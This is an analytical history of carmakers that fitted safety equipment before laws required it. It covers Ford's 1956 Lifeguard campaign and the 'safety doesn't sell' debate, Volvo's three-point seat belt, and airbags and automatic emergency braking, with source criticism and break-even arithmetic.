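# Volvo, Mercedes-Benz and Other Carmakers That Adopted Safety Features Early

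## Why a carmaker might add safety before the law requires it

Safety equipment in cars includes everything a manufacturer fits to prevent crashes or limit the injuries they cause, from brakes and headlights to belts, padding and airbags. Most of this equipment is now covered by mandates, which are laws that require a feature on all new cars of a given kind. Some carmakers, called early voluntary adopters here, fitted important features years before a mandate and before most of their rivals. Ford promoted seat belts and padded dashboards in 1956. Volvo began fitting the three-point belt, which has three anchor points and holds both the chest and the pelvis, at the end of the 1950s. Mercedes-Benz offered airbags to American buyers in the 1984 model year, eight years after General Motors (GM) had dropped them.

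Adding safety features before the law requires them looks at first like a poor bargain for a carmaker. The firm bears the cost on every car. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports an official estimate of around $23 per vehicle, or $354 million a year across the industry, for a current US rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car when its sensors detect an imminent collision. The benefit comes rarely. William Haddon, a physician who headed the first US federal road-safety agency in the 1960s, estimated that in at least one car in five somebody would at some time be injured by striking the interior. His estimate appears in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem* (Haddon, 2021), a paper from about 1967 that went online much later. If a car lasts ten years, that is about one chance in fifty each year.

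Buyers also had trouble judging what the equipment was worth, because they could feel in the showroom that a belt was uncomfortable but had no way to test its protection. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, reports that many Americans in the mid-1950s believed a person thrown clear of a crash stood a better chance, and that a belt would trap its wearer if the car sank or caught fire. Researchers at Cornell University published evidence against the first belief in December 1954. Police and doctors had filled out detailed reports on every wreck in the sample areas, and these showed that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Yet the Cornell team declined to say how many deaths belts would prevent, and other estimates ranged from 35 to 50 percent.

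Rivals could easily copy such features. Old Cars Weekly's *Safety first* notes that Chevrolet, a GM brand, offered seat belts and a padded dashboard as options in the same model year as Ford's package. Specialist suppliers already made belts, so a competitor did not need to invent anything.

### The second collision, and who gets the protection

Engineers can reduce injuries by preventing crashes, as better brakes do, or by protecting people during them. Belts, padding and airbags protect people by softening the "second collision", in which occupants still moving at the car's original speed hit the inside of a car that is already stopping. According to *The Rough Road To Air Bags*, in Invention & Technology, occupants start to leave their seats within 40 milliseconds of the first impact and strike the interior about 90 milliseconds after it. The magazine credits the term "second collision"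 to an Indiana police sergeant of the late 1940s. He was probably Elmer Paul, whose 1949 crash research, according to Ronan, first revealed a pattern of injuries from ejection and from striking the car's interior.

For a long time most people thought road safety meant only preventing crashes. Haddon traces the idea of also protecting people during a crash to Hugh De Haven, who survived a serious crash as a pilot in the First World War and wondered why others had died in milder ones. In 1942 De Haven published a study of people who had lived through falls of up to 150 feet. He and later researchers concluded that the human body can withstand large impacts if something holds it and spreads the force. This protection is harder for a buyer to observe than crash prevention, because a driver may notice better brakes in an ordinary hard stop but sees the benefit of a belt or an airbag only in a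 crash.

A safety feature's private benefit is the protection it gives the person who buys the car, and its external benefit is the protection it gives everyone else. The benefit of a driver's seat belt is mostly private, while almost all the benefit of a softer front end goes to pedestrians. Haddon estimated that about one vehicle in thirty would at some time hit a pedestrian hard enough to injure or kill, and complained that designers had done little about the sharp ridges on the fronts of cars. Many features provide both kinds of benefit. For example, automatic emergency braking protects people in both cars when it prevents a rear-end collision.

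Buyers have less reason to pay for features that protect people outside the car, so one would expect carmakers to add them more slowly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator, raised this worry when it made automatic emergency braking compulsory. Its rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), covers braking for pedestrians as well as for other cars. NHTSA doubted that its earlier experience with safety ratings showed how fast pedestrian braking would spread, because this feature protects "someone other than a vehicle occupant". Motor vehicles killed 6,272 pedestrians in the United States in 2019, or 17 percent of road deaths there.

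### When standard equipment pays for itself

A carmaker can sell a safety feature as an option, at extra cost to the buyer, or as standard equipment, included in the price of every car of a model. An option carries little risk per car. As an invented example, suppose a feature costs $50 to fit and sells for $70, and one in ten of 100,000 buyers orders it. The firm earns $200,000 on the feature even if it attracts no new customers. But the other 90,000 buyers, and anyone who later owns their cars, go without it.

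Standard equipment reaches everyone, but the firm then pays for the feature on cars whose buyers would not have ordered it. If N is the number of cars it would sell anyway, and margin is its profit on each, standard fitting pays when

(N + extra sales) × (margin + price rise − cost) > N × margin

The left side is profit with the feature and the right side is profit without it. Take another invented case: 100,000 cars, a margin of $500, a feature that costs $50, and a price rise of $20. Profit per car falls from $500 to $470. To earn the original $50 million, the firm must sell about 106,400 cars, so it needs roughly 6,400 extra sales, or 6.4 percent more than before. (Ford's real costs belong with its 1956 campaign.)

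The number of extra sales the firm needs depends heavily on the price rise. If buyers accept the full $50, it needs none, and if they accept no increase, it needs about 11,100. How much they will accept depends on their willingness to pay, the most they would give for the feature, which economists have since tried to measure. The number also depends on the margin. With a margin of $2,000 and everything else unchanged, the firm needs about 1,500 extra sales, which may help explain why expensive makes such as Mercedes-Benz appear so often among the early adopters.

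The condition leaves out fixed costs and rivals' responses, both of which make the decision harder. If design, testing and tooling add a fixed cost of $1 million a year in the invented case, the required extra sales rise from 6,400 to about 8,500. If rivals eventually fit the same feature, the extra sales may disappear while the cost remains, and the firm then earns $3 million a year less than it did at the start. Larger volumes can make the decision easier by lowering the cost of each unit.

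### Reasons other than extra sales

A firm might still move early to prevent a stricter law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled a version of this idea for environmental rules. Consumers must spend time and money to win a law, so they campaign only if the law would improve matters enough. Suppose (with invented numbers again) that a strict law would be worth $12 million to them and a campaign would cost $10 million, so they would campaign. If firms first make voluntary improvements worth $3 million, the law would add only $9 million, which is less than the campaign would cost.

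One drawback of acting early, which Maxwell points out in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, is that a firm that does a great deal voluntarily shows regulators that its costs are low, and so invites strict enforcement if a law arrives anyway. Something similar happened to the whole car industry with automatic emergency braking (AEB). In 2016 twenty manufacturers promised to make a low-speed version standard on nearly all new light vehicles by September 2022, and about 90 percent of those built in 2022 had AEB. The US safety regulator, NHTSA, still issued a mandate. Congress had ordered a rule in 2021, and the agency found that most deaths and injuries happened at speeds above those covered by the promise. It also cited the good performance of cars already on sale as evidence that a tougher standard was practicable.

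The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. In April 2026, Harris, Cheatum and Brown wrote in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation and a regulatory freeze had left carmakers unsure whether the September 2029 deadline would hold, and in what form.

Fear of lawsuits is a weaker explanation for the earliest cases, at least in the United States. American courts had mostly held that a carmaker had no duty to protect people in a collision that its design had not caused. Erling Larsen sued GM after a head-on crash in 1964 drove the steering mechanism of a Chevrolet Corvair into his head. GM argued that it had "no duty whatsoever" to make a car safer to occupy during an impact. Judge Gibson (1968) rejected that argument for the appeals court in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation*, holding that a manufacturer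 must take reasonable care to limit injuries from collisions because collisions are a foreseeable part of driving. The court judged reasonable care by the state of the art, so one firm's new equipment could in principle raise the standard for its rivals. Liability could also discourage innovation. Eaton, a parts supplier that had worked on airbags since 1964, gave up in 1978, citing a limited market and the threat of product-liability suits.

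Adding a safety feature early also lets a carmaker learn from it while few cars have it. GM put airbags in 1,000 Chevrolet Impalas of the 1973 model year as a field trial, while the government was pressing for passive restraints, which protect occupants in a crash without any action on their part. Ford's president, Donald Petersen, explained a later airbag option partly as a way to "test customer acceptance".

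Some decisions depended heavily on particular managers. Ronan credits Ford's safety programme to the support of Robert McNamara, the head of the Ford Division, and Alex Haynes, its chief safety engineer, while GM's engineering leadership tried to discourage seat belts. Yet by the early 1970s GM led the industry in airbags. Invention & Technology gives much of the credit to Edward Cole, an engineer who was GM's president from 1967 to 1974. Regulation had also changed by then, so Cole's conviction cannot be the whole explanation, but GM's change is hard to explain without it.

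Finally, a firm may hope that one feature will give it a reputation for safety that helps sell its other cars. This works best when buyers can check the claim, and most rely on someone else's tests for that. NHTSA publishes safety ratings, but they do not cover every feature. CBT News' *NHTSA delays 5-Star Safety Ratings, new crash prevention rules until 2027* reports that the agency postponed ratings that include pedestrian AEB from the 2026 to the 2027 model year after carmakers asked for more time. Ratings also do not ensure that every car gets a feature. NHTSA found that electronic stability control (ESC), which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, reached only about 70 percent of vehicles while it was part of the ratings programme.

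### What a patent lets its owner do

A patent lets its owner stop anyone else from making, using or selling an invention for a limited term in the country that granted the patent. In return, the owner must publish how the invention works. The owner can keep the invention for its own products or charge other firms for a licence. Two firms can sign a cross-licence to use each other's patents. If the owner lets everyone use the invention without payment, the patent is called an open patent.

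How a carmaker uses its patent on a safety feature changes the break-even calculation. Keeping the feature exclusive makes the extra sales last longer, while licensing it brings in fees that offset the cost. A carmaker that opens the patent gives up both benefits, so any commercial return has to come from reputation or from parts getting cheaper once the whole industry buys them.

Even an owner who insists on exclusivity may not keep rivals out, because a patent covers a specific design and they may find another. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, by the German patent office (DPMA), dates Volvo's Swedish application for the three-point belt to 29 August 1958, but a French inventor had patented a four-point belt in 1903, and lap belts were already in use. A patent can also expire before carmakers adopt the invention. John Hetrick, a Pennsylvania engineering technician, received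 an American patent for an airbag in 1953. His wife wrote to the Detroit carmakers, and some sent back forms, but no deal followed. American patents then lasted seventeen years, so his expired in 1970, before GM put its first airbag cars on the road, and he never earned anything from it.

Sharing patents does not always speed up a technology. Pop History Dig's *Smog Conspiracy* recounts how the US Justice Department sued the Detroit carmakers in 1969 over an alleged agreement to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers shared the relevant patents under a cross-licence.

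### The cases

The same questions apply to each case: who paid for the feature, who benefited, whether buyers could verify the benefit, and how rivals got it. The table gives each case's starting point and the date of the American mandate that followed.

| Date | Case | First offered as | Mainly protects | US mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Ford: belts, padding, stronger door latches, safer steering wheel | Some items standard, belts and padding as options | Occupants | Belts, 1968 |
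| 1958–59 | Volvo: three-point belt | Standard equipment | Occupants | Belts, 1968 |
| 1969 | Detroit carmakers: lawsuit over shared pollution-control patents | Cross-licence between firms | The public | Emission limits, 1968 models |
| 1974–76 | General Motors: airbags | Option | Front-seat occupants | Airbags, phased in 1996–98 |
| From 1978 | Mercedes-Benz: anti-lock brakes (ABS), which keep the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer, and later ESC | ABS as an option | Occupants and other road users | ESC, 2011 |
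| 1984–90 | Mercedes-Benz and Chrysler: airbags | Option, then standard equipment | Front-seat occupants | Airbags, phased in 1996–98 |
| From 2008 | Volvo, Subaru and others: AEB | Standard on some models, option on others | Occupants, people in other cars, pedestrians | September 2029, under challenge |

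## Ford's 1956 safety campaign

Nash Motors, one of the smaller American carmakers, put lap belts in 40,000 cars in 1949. A year later, the company found only about 1,000 in use. George Romney, president of American Motors, which by then made Nash cars, told a congressional subcommittee in 1957 that customers had asked dealers to take the belts out. Ronan reports that opponents of belts cited Nash's experience as proof that buyers would never accept them.

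Nash, however, did not promote the belts in its literature, and they came with optional reclining front seats, according to Curbside Classic's *Vintage Brochure 1956 Ford Seat Belts Selling Safety Ahead of Its Time*. Many of these owners had presumably wanted a reclining seat and got a belt with it, so Nash's experience is weak evidence of how buyers would respond if a large carmaker explained what belts were for and let them choose. Ford tried this with its 1956 models.

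### The Lifeguard package

Alex Haynes, Ford's chief safety engineer, and Fletcher Platt, its manager of traffic safety, began studying crash injuries in 1951. In 1955 Ford compared 81 crashed cars that had belts with 81 that did not, matched by make, weight, seating position, type of accident and speed of impact. It found about 60 percent less injury with belts. Matching by speed addresses the concern that belted drivers had gentler crashes, but 81 cars in each group are too few to show much about deaths.

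Ford called the resulting equipment "Lifeguard Design". It had five parts, and the buyer of any 1956 Ford got three of them without asking.

| Part | How it worked | Offered as |
|---|---|---|
| Door latches | Steel plates gripped the lock so that the door stayed shut in a crash | Standard equipment |
| Steering wheel | The hub sat well below the rim, so the wheel gave way slowly under the driver's chest | Standard equipment |
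| Rearview mirror | A plastic backing held the glass together when it broke | Standard equipment |
| Padding | Foam covered the top of the instrument panel and the sun visors | Option |
| Seat belts | Lap belts, anchored to the car's structure | Option |

Sources differ on the prices of the options. A list in Gardiner's *1956 Ford & Meteor Brochures Facts Stats Archives*, an enthusiast's site that reproduces Ford's October 1955 brochure, gives $5 for a single belt, $18 for the padding, and $27 for the padding with two front belts. Ronan, relying on a pre-launch magazine report, gives $16 for the padding and $25 for the padding with belts. Dealers charged about $12 more to install a pair of belts. Ronan states that Ford supplied the options at cost, while Ford later said it sold them below cost. Either way, the company was not trying to profit from the options themselves, so any commercial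 return had to come from selling more cars.

At about $5 a belt, putting five belts in each of 1.5 million cars would have cost Ford $37.5 million, which it would have had to recover through higher prices or extra sales. Ronan adds that the company was unsure how buyers would respond to a device few of them understood. Cost and doubt about demand do not entirely explain the decision not to make belts standard, since Ford could have fitted two front belts to every car for about $15 million.

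The supply of buckles was another obstacle, though Ronan does not connect it with the decision. Robert McNamara, the head of the Ford Division, told Congress in 1956 that buckle makers were used to supplying the aircraft market with about 50 a month, and that Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 a day. The makers could not meet even that demand, and belts for every seat would have required more than 20,000 buckles a day.

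McNamara had several reasons for backing the package. Ford had barely changed the look of its cars for 1956, while its main rival, Chevrolet, had restyled. Some critics thought safety was simply the best theme available to a division expecting a bad year. McNamara also warned colleagues that the government would step in if carmakers did nothing. He seems to have believed in seat belts too. According to *The Outsider*, a profile of McNamara in *Invention & Technology*, he had them fitted to the thousand or so cars in the division's own fleet, though hardly any executives used them. A driver in Dallas asked McNamara whether he didn't trust his driving when he buckled up in a company car.

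### The advertising, and GM's response

Ford first took its campaign to specialists. Weingroff (2003), in *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety*, a history written at the Federal Highway Administration, describes a two-day forum in September 1955 at which Ford crashed four new cars in front of 150 experts. At the closing lunch, Benson Ford announced that the company did not regard the designs as "competitive sales secrets" and would give the specifications to any carmaker that wanted them. He hoped rivals would improve on them and the industry would start to "fight for safety leadership".

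The public campaign started on September 18, 1955, with full-page newspaper and magazine advertisements. Ford put the director of Cornell University's crash-injury project on national television to introduce the cars and arranged live demonstrations in which a crane lifted a car by its seat belt. Dealers received brochures with pictures of crashed Fords beside crashed Chevrolets. Ronan says no carmaker had previously advertised safety in general as a major selling point.

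Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 percent, or about $5 million, to about $21.8 million. It set aside a third of the new budget, about $7.3 million, for safety. Unless Ford had already been spending heavily on safety advertising, this left roughly $2 million less than the year before to advertise everything else, in a year when its styling needed promotion.

GM had opposed seat belts from the start. It held that carmakers should leave accident prevention to driver training, policing and road design, and it had little interest in reducing injuries. Charles Chayne, its engineering vice-president, said that belts "just define where you will fold under pressure". In 1955 Ford offered Cornell a large contribution to expand its crash research. The project's director turned it down because funding from a single company might make the results look biased, so Haynes arranged for him to ask Chrysler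 and GM as well. Chrysler matched Ford's grant, and together the two companies gave $600,000 from 1955 through 1957. Chayne refused, and so did GM's president and honorary chairman when the director appealed to them.

GM also worked through the industry's trade association. Howard Gandelot, GM's safety engineer, chaired a committee on seat belts that concluded in 1955 that it would be "unethical" to recommend them until somebody knew whether they helped or hurt in major collisions. The committee relied on an Ohio State University experiment in which researchers belted drugged dogs into a cage and dropped it. An engineer pointed out that the researchers had used window washers' belts, strapped across the dogs' stomachs. Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the committee's report, and the association never released it.

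GM nevertheless offered belts as an option on its 1956 cars. Ronan dates the decision to late fall 1955 and credits Ford's advertising, but the timing is doubtful. Weingroff found that the September 1955 issue of *Public Safety*, the National Safety Council's magazine, already listed optional belts among the plans of Buick, a GM brand. GM may have been responding to Ford and Chrysler, which had both announced optional belts earlier that year. The head of Buick told the magazine that he doubted how much protection belts gave. Early in 1956, Consumers Union, the product-testing group, tested 39 brands of belts and rejected 26, including those GM offered on Chevrolets and Pontiacs.

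### The retreat

Ford kept pace with Chevrolet until late December 1955, when GM began to pull ahead. In late January 1956 Ford's top management ordered the public relations department to play down safety and promote performance and styling, and the new advertisements appeared in March. By late summer Ford's advertising did not mention safety. The safety campaign had lasted about six months.

According to Invention & Technology, Henry Ford II, the company's head, complained to a reporter that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars". McNamara's job was briefly in danger. In the magazine's account, a young regional sales manager, Lee Iacocca, rescued the year's sales with a credit offer that let buyers put 20 percent down and pay $56 a month for a 1956 Ford.

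Ford dropped the safety theme but kept the equipment and added more for 1957. Weingroff quotes a survey of that year's models in *Public Safety* that lists recessed knobs, stronger door locks, softer padding and a wider frame on the Fords. Ronan's claim that Ford introduced no new safety features for 1957 is wrong.

Other carmakers drew a broader lesson from the episode, which, along with the Nash belts, became the standard evidence for the slogan "safety doesn't sell". Time's 1966 essay *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer* reported that carmakers were still citing the 1956 Ford, and called it "a dud". Museums and magazines have since repeated the verdict. The Henry Ford's note on one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, concludes that selling safety did not increase car sales, and Invention & Technology called the package "a miserable failure".

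### Did buyers want the equipment?

Ronan's report is the main attempt to test the slogan, but it is not neutral. The Department of Transportation commissioned it for NHTSA, which writes the car safety rules and in 1979 had an interest in showing that buyers wanted safety and that carmakers had misjudged them. Much of Ronan's evidence about demand is also secondhand, from a Harvard dissertation and from Ralph Nader, the lawyer whose 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked the industry.

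Ford announced in November 1956 that 45 percent of that year's cars had optional padding and that one buyer in seven had ordered seat belts. It said no option in its history had caught on so fast. In their first years, 6 percent of buyers had ordered tinted glass, 4 percent power steering, and 25 percent an automatic transmission. The comparison favors padding, because it was cheap and sold at cost, while an automatic transmission was a major purchase. Curbside Classic gives 43 percent for padding instead of 45.

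The belt figure is less certain. Ronan also reports that 11.2 percent of 1956 Fords had belts, and does not explain the difference from one in seven (14.3 percent). Some popular histories say only 2 percent of buyers took the $27 package. The shortage of buckles supports the higher figures, but it shows only that demand exceeded Ford's orders, and Ford had expected little demand.

A better test is to compare Ford with carmakers that offered belts but did not build a campaign around them. Ronan estimates that 5 to 7 percent of all buyers of 1956 cars took belts, and puts the total at 304,215 belts. That number is exactly 5 percent of the 6,084,316 cars he says the industry built, so it must be an estimate of cars with belts. Ford Division would account for about 164,000 of those cars, based on 11.2 percent of its nearly 1.47 million customers. The remaining cars would mean that around 3 percent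 of other buyers took belts. Ford buyers were therefore nearly four times as likely to order belts as other buyers.

Part of that gap may exist because people who already wanted belts had reason to go to a Ford dealer, though attracting those buyers would also have been a success for Ford. In a survey at the Chicago Automobile Show, 31 percent of people who said they would like to buy a Ford gave safety as their main reason. Among people who bought one, the figure was 14 percent, according to questionnaire results that McNamara released in 1957. Ford does not seem to have asked how many of them would have bought a Ford anyway.

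Almost half of Ford buyers wanted padding, but most declined seat belts, which cost about $5 each before installation. The campaign probably increased demand for both.

### Did the campaign sell cars?

The slogan was mainly about car sales, and the evidence on sales is much harder to interpret. Ronan bases his case on market share. Ford's share of new registrations, counting all its brands, rose from 27.6 percent in 1955 to 28.4 percent in 1956, while GM's stayed at 50.8 percent and Chrysler's fell from 16.8 to 15.5 percent. Some Ford officials believed that safety had sold about 200,000 more cars than the company expected in a bad year.

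Ford's rise in market share does not show that the safety campaign helped. By Ronan's own account, Ford's share was still around 27 percent in February 1956, five months into the campaign. It reached about 28.5 percent only by the end of the model year, after Ford had returned to advertising performance and Iacocca's credit offer had gone national. If the annual figures are for calendar years, as registration figures usually are, the 1956 figure covers barely two months of safety advertising, while the 1955 figure covers more than three. Ford's share also rose in 1957, to 30.4 percent, without a safety campaign.

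Ronan also gives two conflicting figures for the industry's decline. In one place he has output falling 14.7 percent, by 1,046,109 cars to 6,084,316, and in another he has sales falling 26.6 percent. He puts Ford's decline at 25.5 percent, which is slightly better than the industry's by the second figure but far worse by the first. He most likely mixed counts by model year, which begins in the fall, with counts by calendar year. If so, 26.6 percent is probably the right comparison for Ford, but Ronan does not say.

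The case against the campaign has the same problem. Invention & Technology reports that Chevrolet outsold Ford by 67,000 cars in 1955 and by 190,000 in 1956, an apparently clear defeat for Ford. Robert Lacey, in a 1986 history of the company quoted by Weingroff, wrote that Chevrolet's advantage widened by "nearly 300 percent". An increase from 67,000 to 190,000 is 184 percent, so if Lacey used similar figures, he probably confused "nearly three times as large" with "nearly 300 percent larger".

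*Sales Ad Saturday*, a short web article on the campaign, reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that Chevrolet led Ford by about 250,000 cars in 1955 and that Ford narrowed the gap substantially in 1956. Its model-year figures show production falling 3 percent at Ford, 8 percent at Chevrolet, 16 percent at Oldsmobile, 18 percent at Plymouth and 22 percent at Buick. The article is a minor source, and it warns that sales records from the period are unreliable, partly because Ford and Chevrolet accused each other of registering unsold cars. But the model year is the better unit for judging this campaign, because the campaign began with the launch of the 1956 cars.

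Even if Chevrolet's lead did grow, safety advertising may not have been the cause. Chevrolet had new trim, grilles and fenders, 20 models, and a string of stock-car wins that it advertised heavily under the slogan "the hot one's even hotter". Ford was selling nearly the same car as the year before. Comparing the two companies' sales can't separate the effects of styling, racing, price and safety. Running the campaign in only some regions might have helped separate them, but nobody did this.

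Lacey argues that the campaign failed because motorists took the safety equipment as a sign that Fords were more likely to crash. That is possible, and GM's executives feared something similar for the whole industry, but neither Lacey, as Weingroff quotes him, nor Ronan cites a survey in which buyers said so. A national survey a month after the launch found that almost 60 percent of car owners understood the package's purpose and connected it with Ford.

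The sales record gives no good reason to think that the campaign lost or gained Ford many customers. Ford's managers had less evidence than this in January 1956. They saw Chevrolet's lead growing and changed the campaign because it was the one thing they could change quickly.

### Did General Motors make Ford stop?

Reasonably good records exist of GM's refusal to fund Cornell, its engineers' public statements and its role in the trade association's committee. Some are magazine articles of the time that Congress reprinted. These records show that GM disliked seat belts and tried to keep the industry from endorsing them, but not that it persuaded Ford to end its campaign.

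The claim that GM used its influence to stop the campaign comes mainly from Nader. In his account, a GM executive telephoned Ford's head of sales in December 1955, with the approval of GM's president, Harlow Curtice, to object to the campaign. Other GM executives then appealed to three senior men at Ford who had once worked for GM, including the chairman, Ernest Breech. Ronan repeats the story and states the claim as fact, but his footnotes for the calls lead back to the 1972 edition of Nader's book. In the 1965 passage that Weingroff quotes, Nader wrote only that the campaign ended after an internal struggle at Ford, won by people who agreed with GM's view.

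The story is plausible, since Breech and Lewis Crusoe, another of the three, had come to Ford from GM in 1946, and Ronan describes stiff resistance to McNamara among such men from the beginning. But they could have disliked safety advertising without a telephone call, and they could cite Chevrolet's surge in late December as an argument against it. Unless a letter, a memo or a participant's testimony turns up, the calls are best treated as an allegation.

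### The cost of the delay

Ronan calculates that Ford's reversal delayed seat belts by ten years and caused 200,000 deaths. Ford believed that belts in every vehicle would cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 20,000, and Ronan multiplies that reduction by ten. The figure would be right only if every car on the road had been fitted with belts from the first year, including cars built long before 1956, nearly everyone had worn them, and belts had prevented half of all road deaths, including those of pedestrians.

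Later evidence suggests a much smaller number. In 1966 Time reported an estimate from Cornell's Robert Wolf that universal belt use would reduce deaths by at least 35 percent, or more than 17,000 a year. Only 30 percent of cars had belts by then, and only 36 percent of drivers who had them always wore them. Based on Wolf's estimate, belts would have saved about 6,000 lives a year, or 60,000 over a decade, if every car had been fitted with them and 36 percent of occupants had worn them. This is probably still too high, because carmakers can put belts only in new cars and old cars take years to disappear. People who wore belts some of the time would add a little to the total. The calculation also assumes the whole industry would have followed Ford.

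Ronan also points to a sharp fall in the national death rate per mile driven in the years after the campaign, but belts could have caused only a small part of it, since they were in perhaps one new car in twenty, for one model year. According to Weingroff, the rate fell from 6.05 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1956 to 5.06 in 1960, but it had already halved between 1941 and 1956, before more than a few cars had belts. The Lifeguard parts may well have protected people in the cars that had them. Cornell's researchers reported that the new steering wheel halved chest injuries and that the latches cut door openings by up to 60 percent.

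## Volvo's three-point belt as standard equipment

The belt that Volvo made famous grew out of a campaign against workplace accidents. In the early 1950s Vattenfall, Sweden's state power company, was building about a dozen large power stations and recording staff injuries. Travel accidents rose sharply between 1953 and 1954. According to its company history, Vattenfall asked the manufacturers of its roughly 1,500 vehicles to add seat belts. They showed little interest, arguing that a belt would make motorists think driving was dangerous.

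Vattenfall then gave the job to two of its own engineers, Bengt Odelgard and Per-Olof Weman. They found the belts already on sale inadequate, studied American research, and used a crane to drop cars with dummies inside. Nils Bohlin, the Volvo engineer who designed the later three-point belt, writes in *Refinements of Restraint System Design* (1981) that their first design was a single strap that crossed the chest and passed under both arms. They soon moved the outer anchor above the shoulder and lowered the inner one to make the belt more comfortable, especially for women. The result was the diagonal belt, which ran from one shoulder to the opposite hip and was the most common type in Sweden and much of Europe until the mid-1960s.

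Sweden's road authority issued its first belt regulations in April 1958. In the approval test, a cart carrying a 132-pound dummy hit a barrier at 25 mph and stopped within three inches, an average deceleration of more than 80 times gravity. Approval was voluntary, so shops could sell belts that had never passed. The authority approved the first four belts in August 1958. Two of them were diagonal belts, including one from Volvo.

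Volvo became interested in seat belts in 1956, the year Gunnar Engellau took over as its president. Vattenfall gives most of the credit to Stig Lindgren, a chief surgeon who advised its vehicle safety group and knew Engellau. Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, a company history, adds that one of Engellau's relatives had died in a crash partly because of the faults of a two-point belt. Both accounts may be true, but Volvo is the only source for the relative's death. Bohlin mentions neither Lindgren nor the relative, and writes that Engellau believed in belts and pushed the work along.

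Vattenfall and Volvo also divide the credit differently. *The Seat Belt* (Andreasson and Baeckstroem, 2000), a history published by Vattenfall, counts the three-point belt as part of the research that Vattenfall handed over to industry in 1959. Bohlin calls Vattenfall's work the base for what followed but presents the three-point belt as Volvo's. Volvo applied for its patent in August 1958, before the handover, so it did not simply take over a finished design.

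### What was wrong with the diagonal belt

Volvo sold the diagonal belt as an accessory from 1956 or 1957 (Bohlin gives both years) and made it standard in the front seats of its sport models in 1958. It also began investigating crashes involving its cars. The investigators thought the belt fairly good in most accidents but found two faults that Volvo considered unacceptable. Wearers could still be thrown out when a door burst open, and they could slide forward under the strap, which engineers call submarining.

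Both faults occur because a diagonal strap holds the chest but leaves the pelvis free. The US National Academies attribute nearly half of the lives saved by seat belts to preventing ejection.

Volvo Cars also faults the belt for having its buckle at rib height, where it could injure soft organs. Bohlin does not list this among Volvo's reasons for dropping the belt, although his own design kept metal parts away from the body.

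The investigators cannot have had many crashes to study, since they started work the same year Volvo applied to patent the replacement. The decision probably relied as much on engineering judgment as on field data.

### How Bohlin's belt works

Bohlin came to Volvo in 1958 from the aircraft maker Saab, where he had been in charge of ejection seats and other rescue equipment for pilots. A pilot's full harness was too much trouble for everyday driving. Bohlin made ease of use and comfort his top design goals, because a belt that people would not wear was "meaningless".

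His belt has a strap across the lap and another across the chest, so the load falls on the pelvis and the rib cage, the strongest parts of the body. On the outer side of the seat, the lap strap is anchored low down and the chest strap to the pillar behind the door. On the inner side, both straps meet at a buckle that sits below the hip joint and is fixed directly to the car's structure. From the front, the two straps form a V that points toward the floor.

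The low, fixed buckle is the most important part. In a frontal crash, the chest pushes against the diagonal strap, which pulls on the point where the two straps meet. Since that point cannot rise, the lap strap stays across the hips, below the iliac crest (the upper rim of the hip bone). If the lap strap rides over the crest, the force goes into the abdomen and can damage the organs there and the lower spine.

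A fixed buckle is also easier to use because the wearer can fasten it with one hand. The first buckle had a handle like a pistol's. In Bohlin's design, one adjuster tightened both straps. Bohlin later admitted that the first adjuster, built into the lower outer anchor, was "not too easy to adjust", and Volvo replaced it.

Many rival belts also had three anchor points, but their buckle hung from the inner anchor on a short length of webbing, so the straps met over the abdomen and formed a Y. This design was simpler to install, but wearers could place the loose buckle too high because it felt more comfortable there. In a crash, the chest strap could pull the buckle and lap strap higher still. The Swedish belt maker Klippan applied for a patent on a Y-type belt in 1957 and adopted the design in the early 1960s, then switched to Volvo's layout in 1964. In July 1966, new Swedish rules required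 straps to stay in position under load, which in practice ruled out the Y-type. The rules also banned diagonal belts in seats next to a door.

Bohlin blamed the Y-type for all the serious abdominal injuries that other researchers had attributed to three-point belts. He estimated that Volvo had investigated 50,000 accidents by 1981, about half of them with belts in use, and had found almost no abdominal injuries, all of them minor. *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt* (Bohlin, 1977) also describes a study with Wayne State University of 169 people wearing Volvo belts in frontal crashes. One had a ruptured spleen, and none of the others had injured abdominal organs. These results show that the V-type rarely injured the abdomen, but not how the Y-type would have performed in the same cars and crashes, so the case against the Y-type depends partly on the mechanics of the belts.

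### The rollout, and Volvo's lead over the law

Volvo began selling cars with the three-point belt as standard equipment in 1959, the year given by Vattenfall and by Bohlin in his 1977 and 1981 papers. Volvo Cars' *Volvo's three-point safety belt turns 50* (2009) dates the first car with the new belt to August 13, 1959. DPMA, the German patent office, incorrectly dates the first such car, the Volvo PV 544, to 1958, probably because Volvo Cars introduced that model in August 1958, the same month as the patent application.

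Volvo first made the three-point belt standard in the front seats of the PV 544 and the Amazon in the Nordic countries. It extended this to its American cars in 1963. Volvo's claim to have been the first carmaker to fit safety belts as standard is accurate only for three-point belts, since its own sport models had diagonal belts a year before the Nordic introduction.

| Equipment | Standard on Volvos | Required on new cars in Sweden |
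|---|---|---|
| Three-point belts, front seats | 1959 in Scandinavia, 1963 in the United States | 1969 model year |
| Belts, rear seats | 1967 in some markets | 1970 model year |
| Belts with retractors, front seats | 1968 or 1973 | 1974 model year |
| Belts with retractors, rear seats | 1971 | 1975 model year |

Bohlin's dates give Volvo a ten-year lead for front belts, but the later leads were probably shorter than he suggests. One example is the retractor, a reel that lets the wearer move but locks in an emergency. In 1981 Bohlin wrote that Volvo made front retractors standard in 1968, six years before the law required them, but in 1977 he had written that only some de luxe models had them until 1973.

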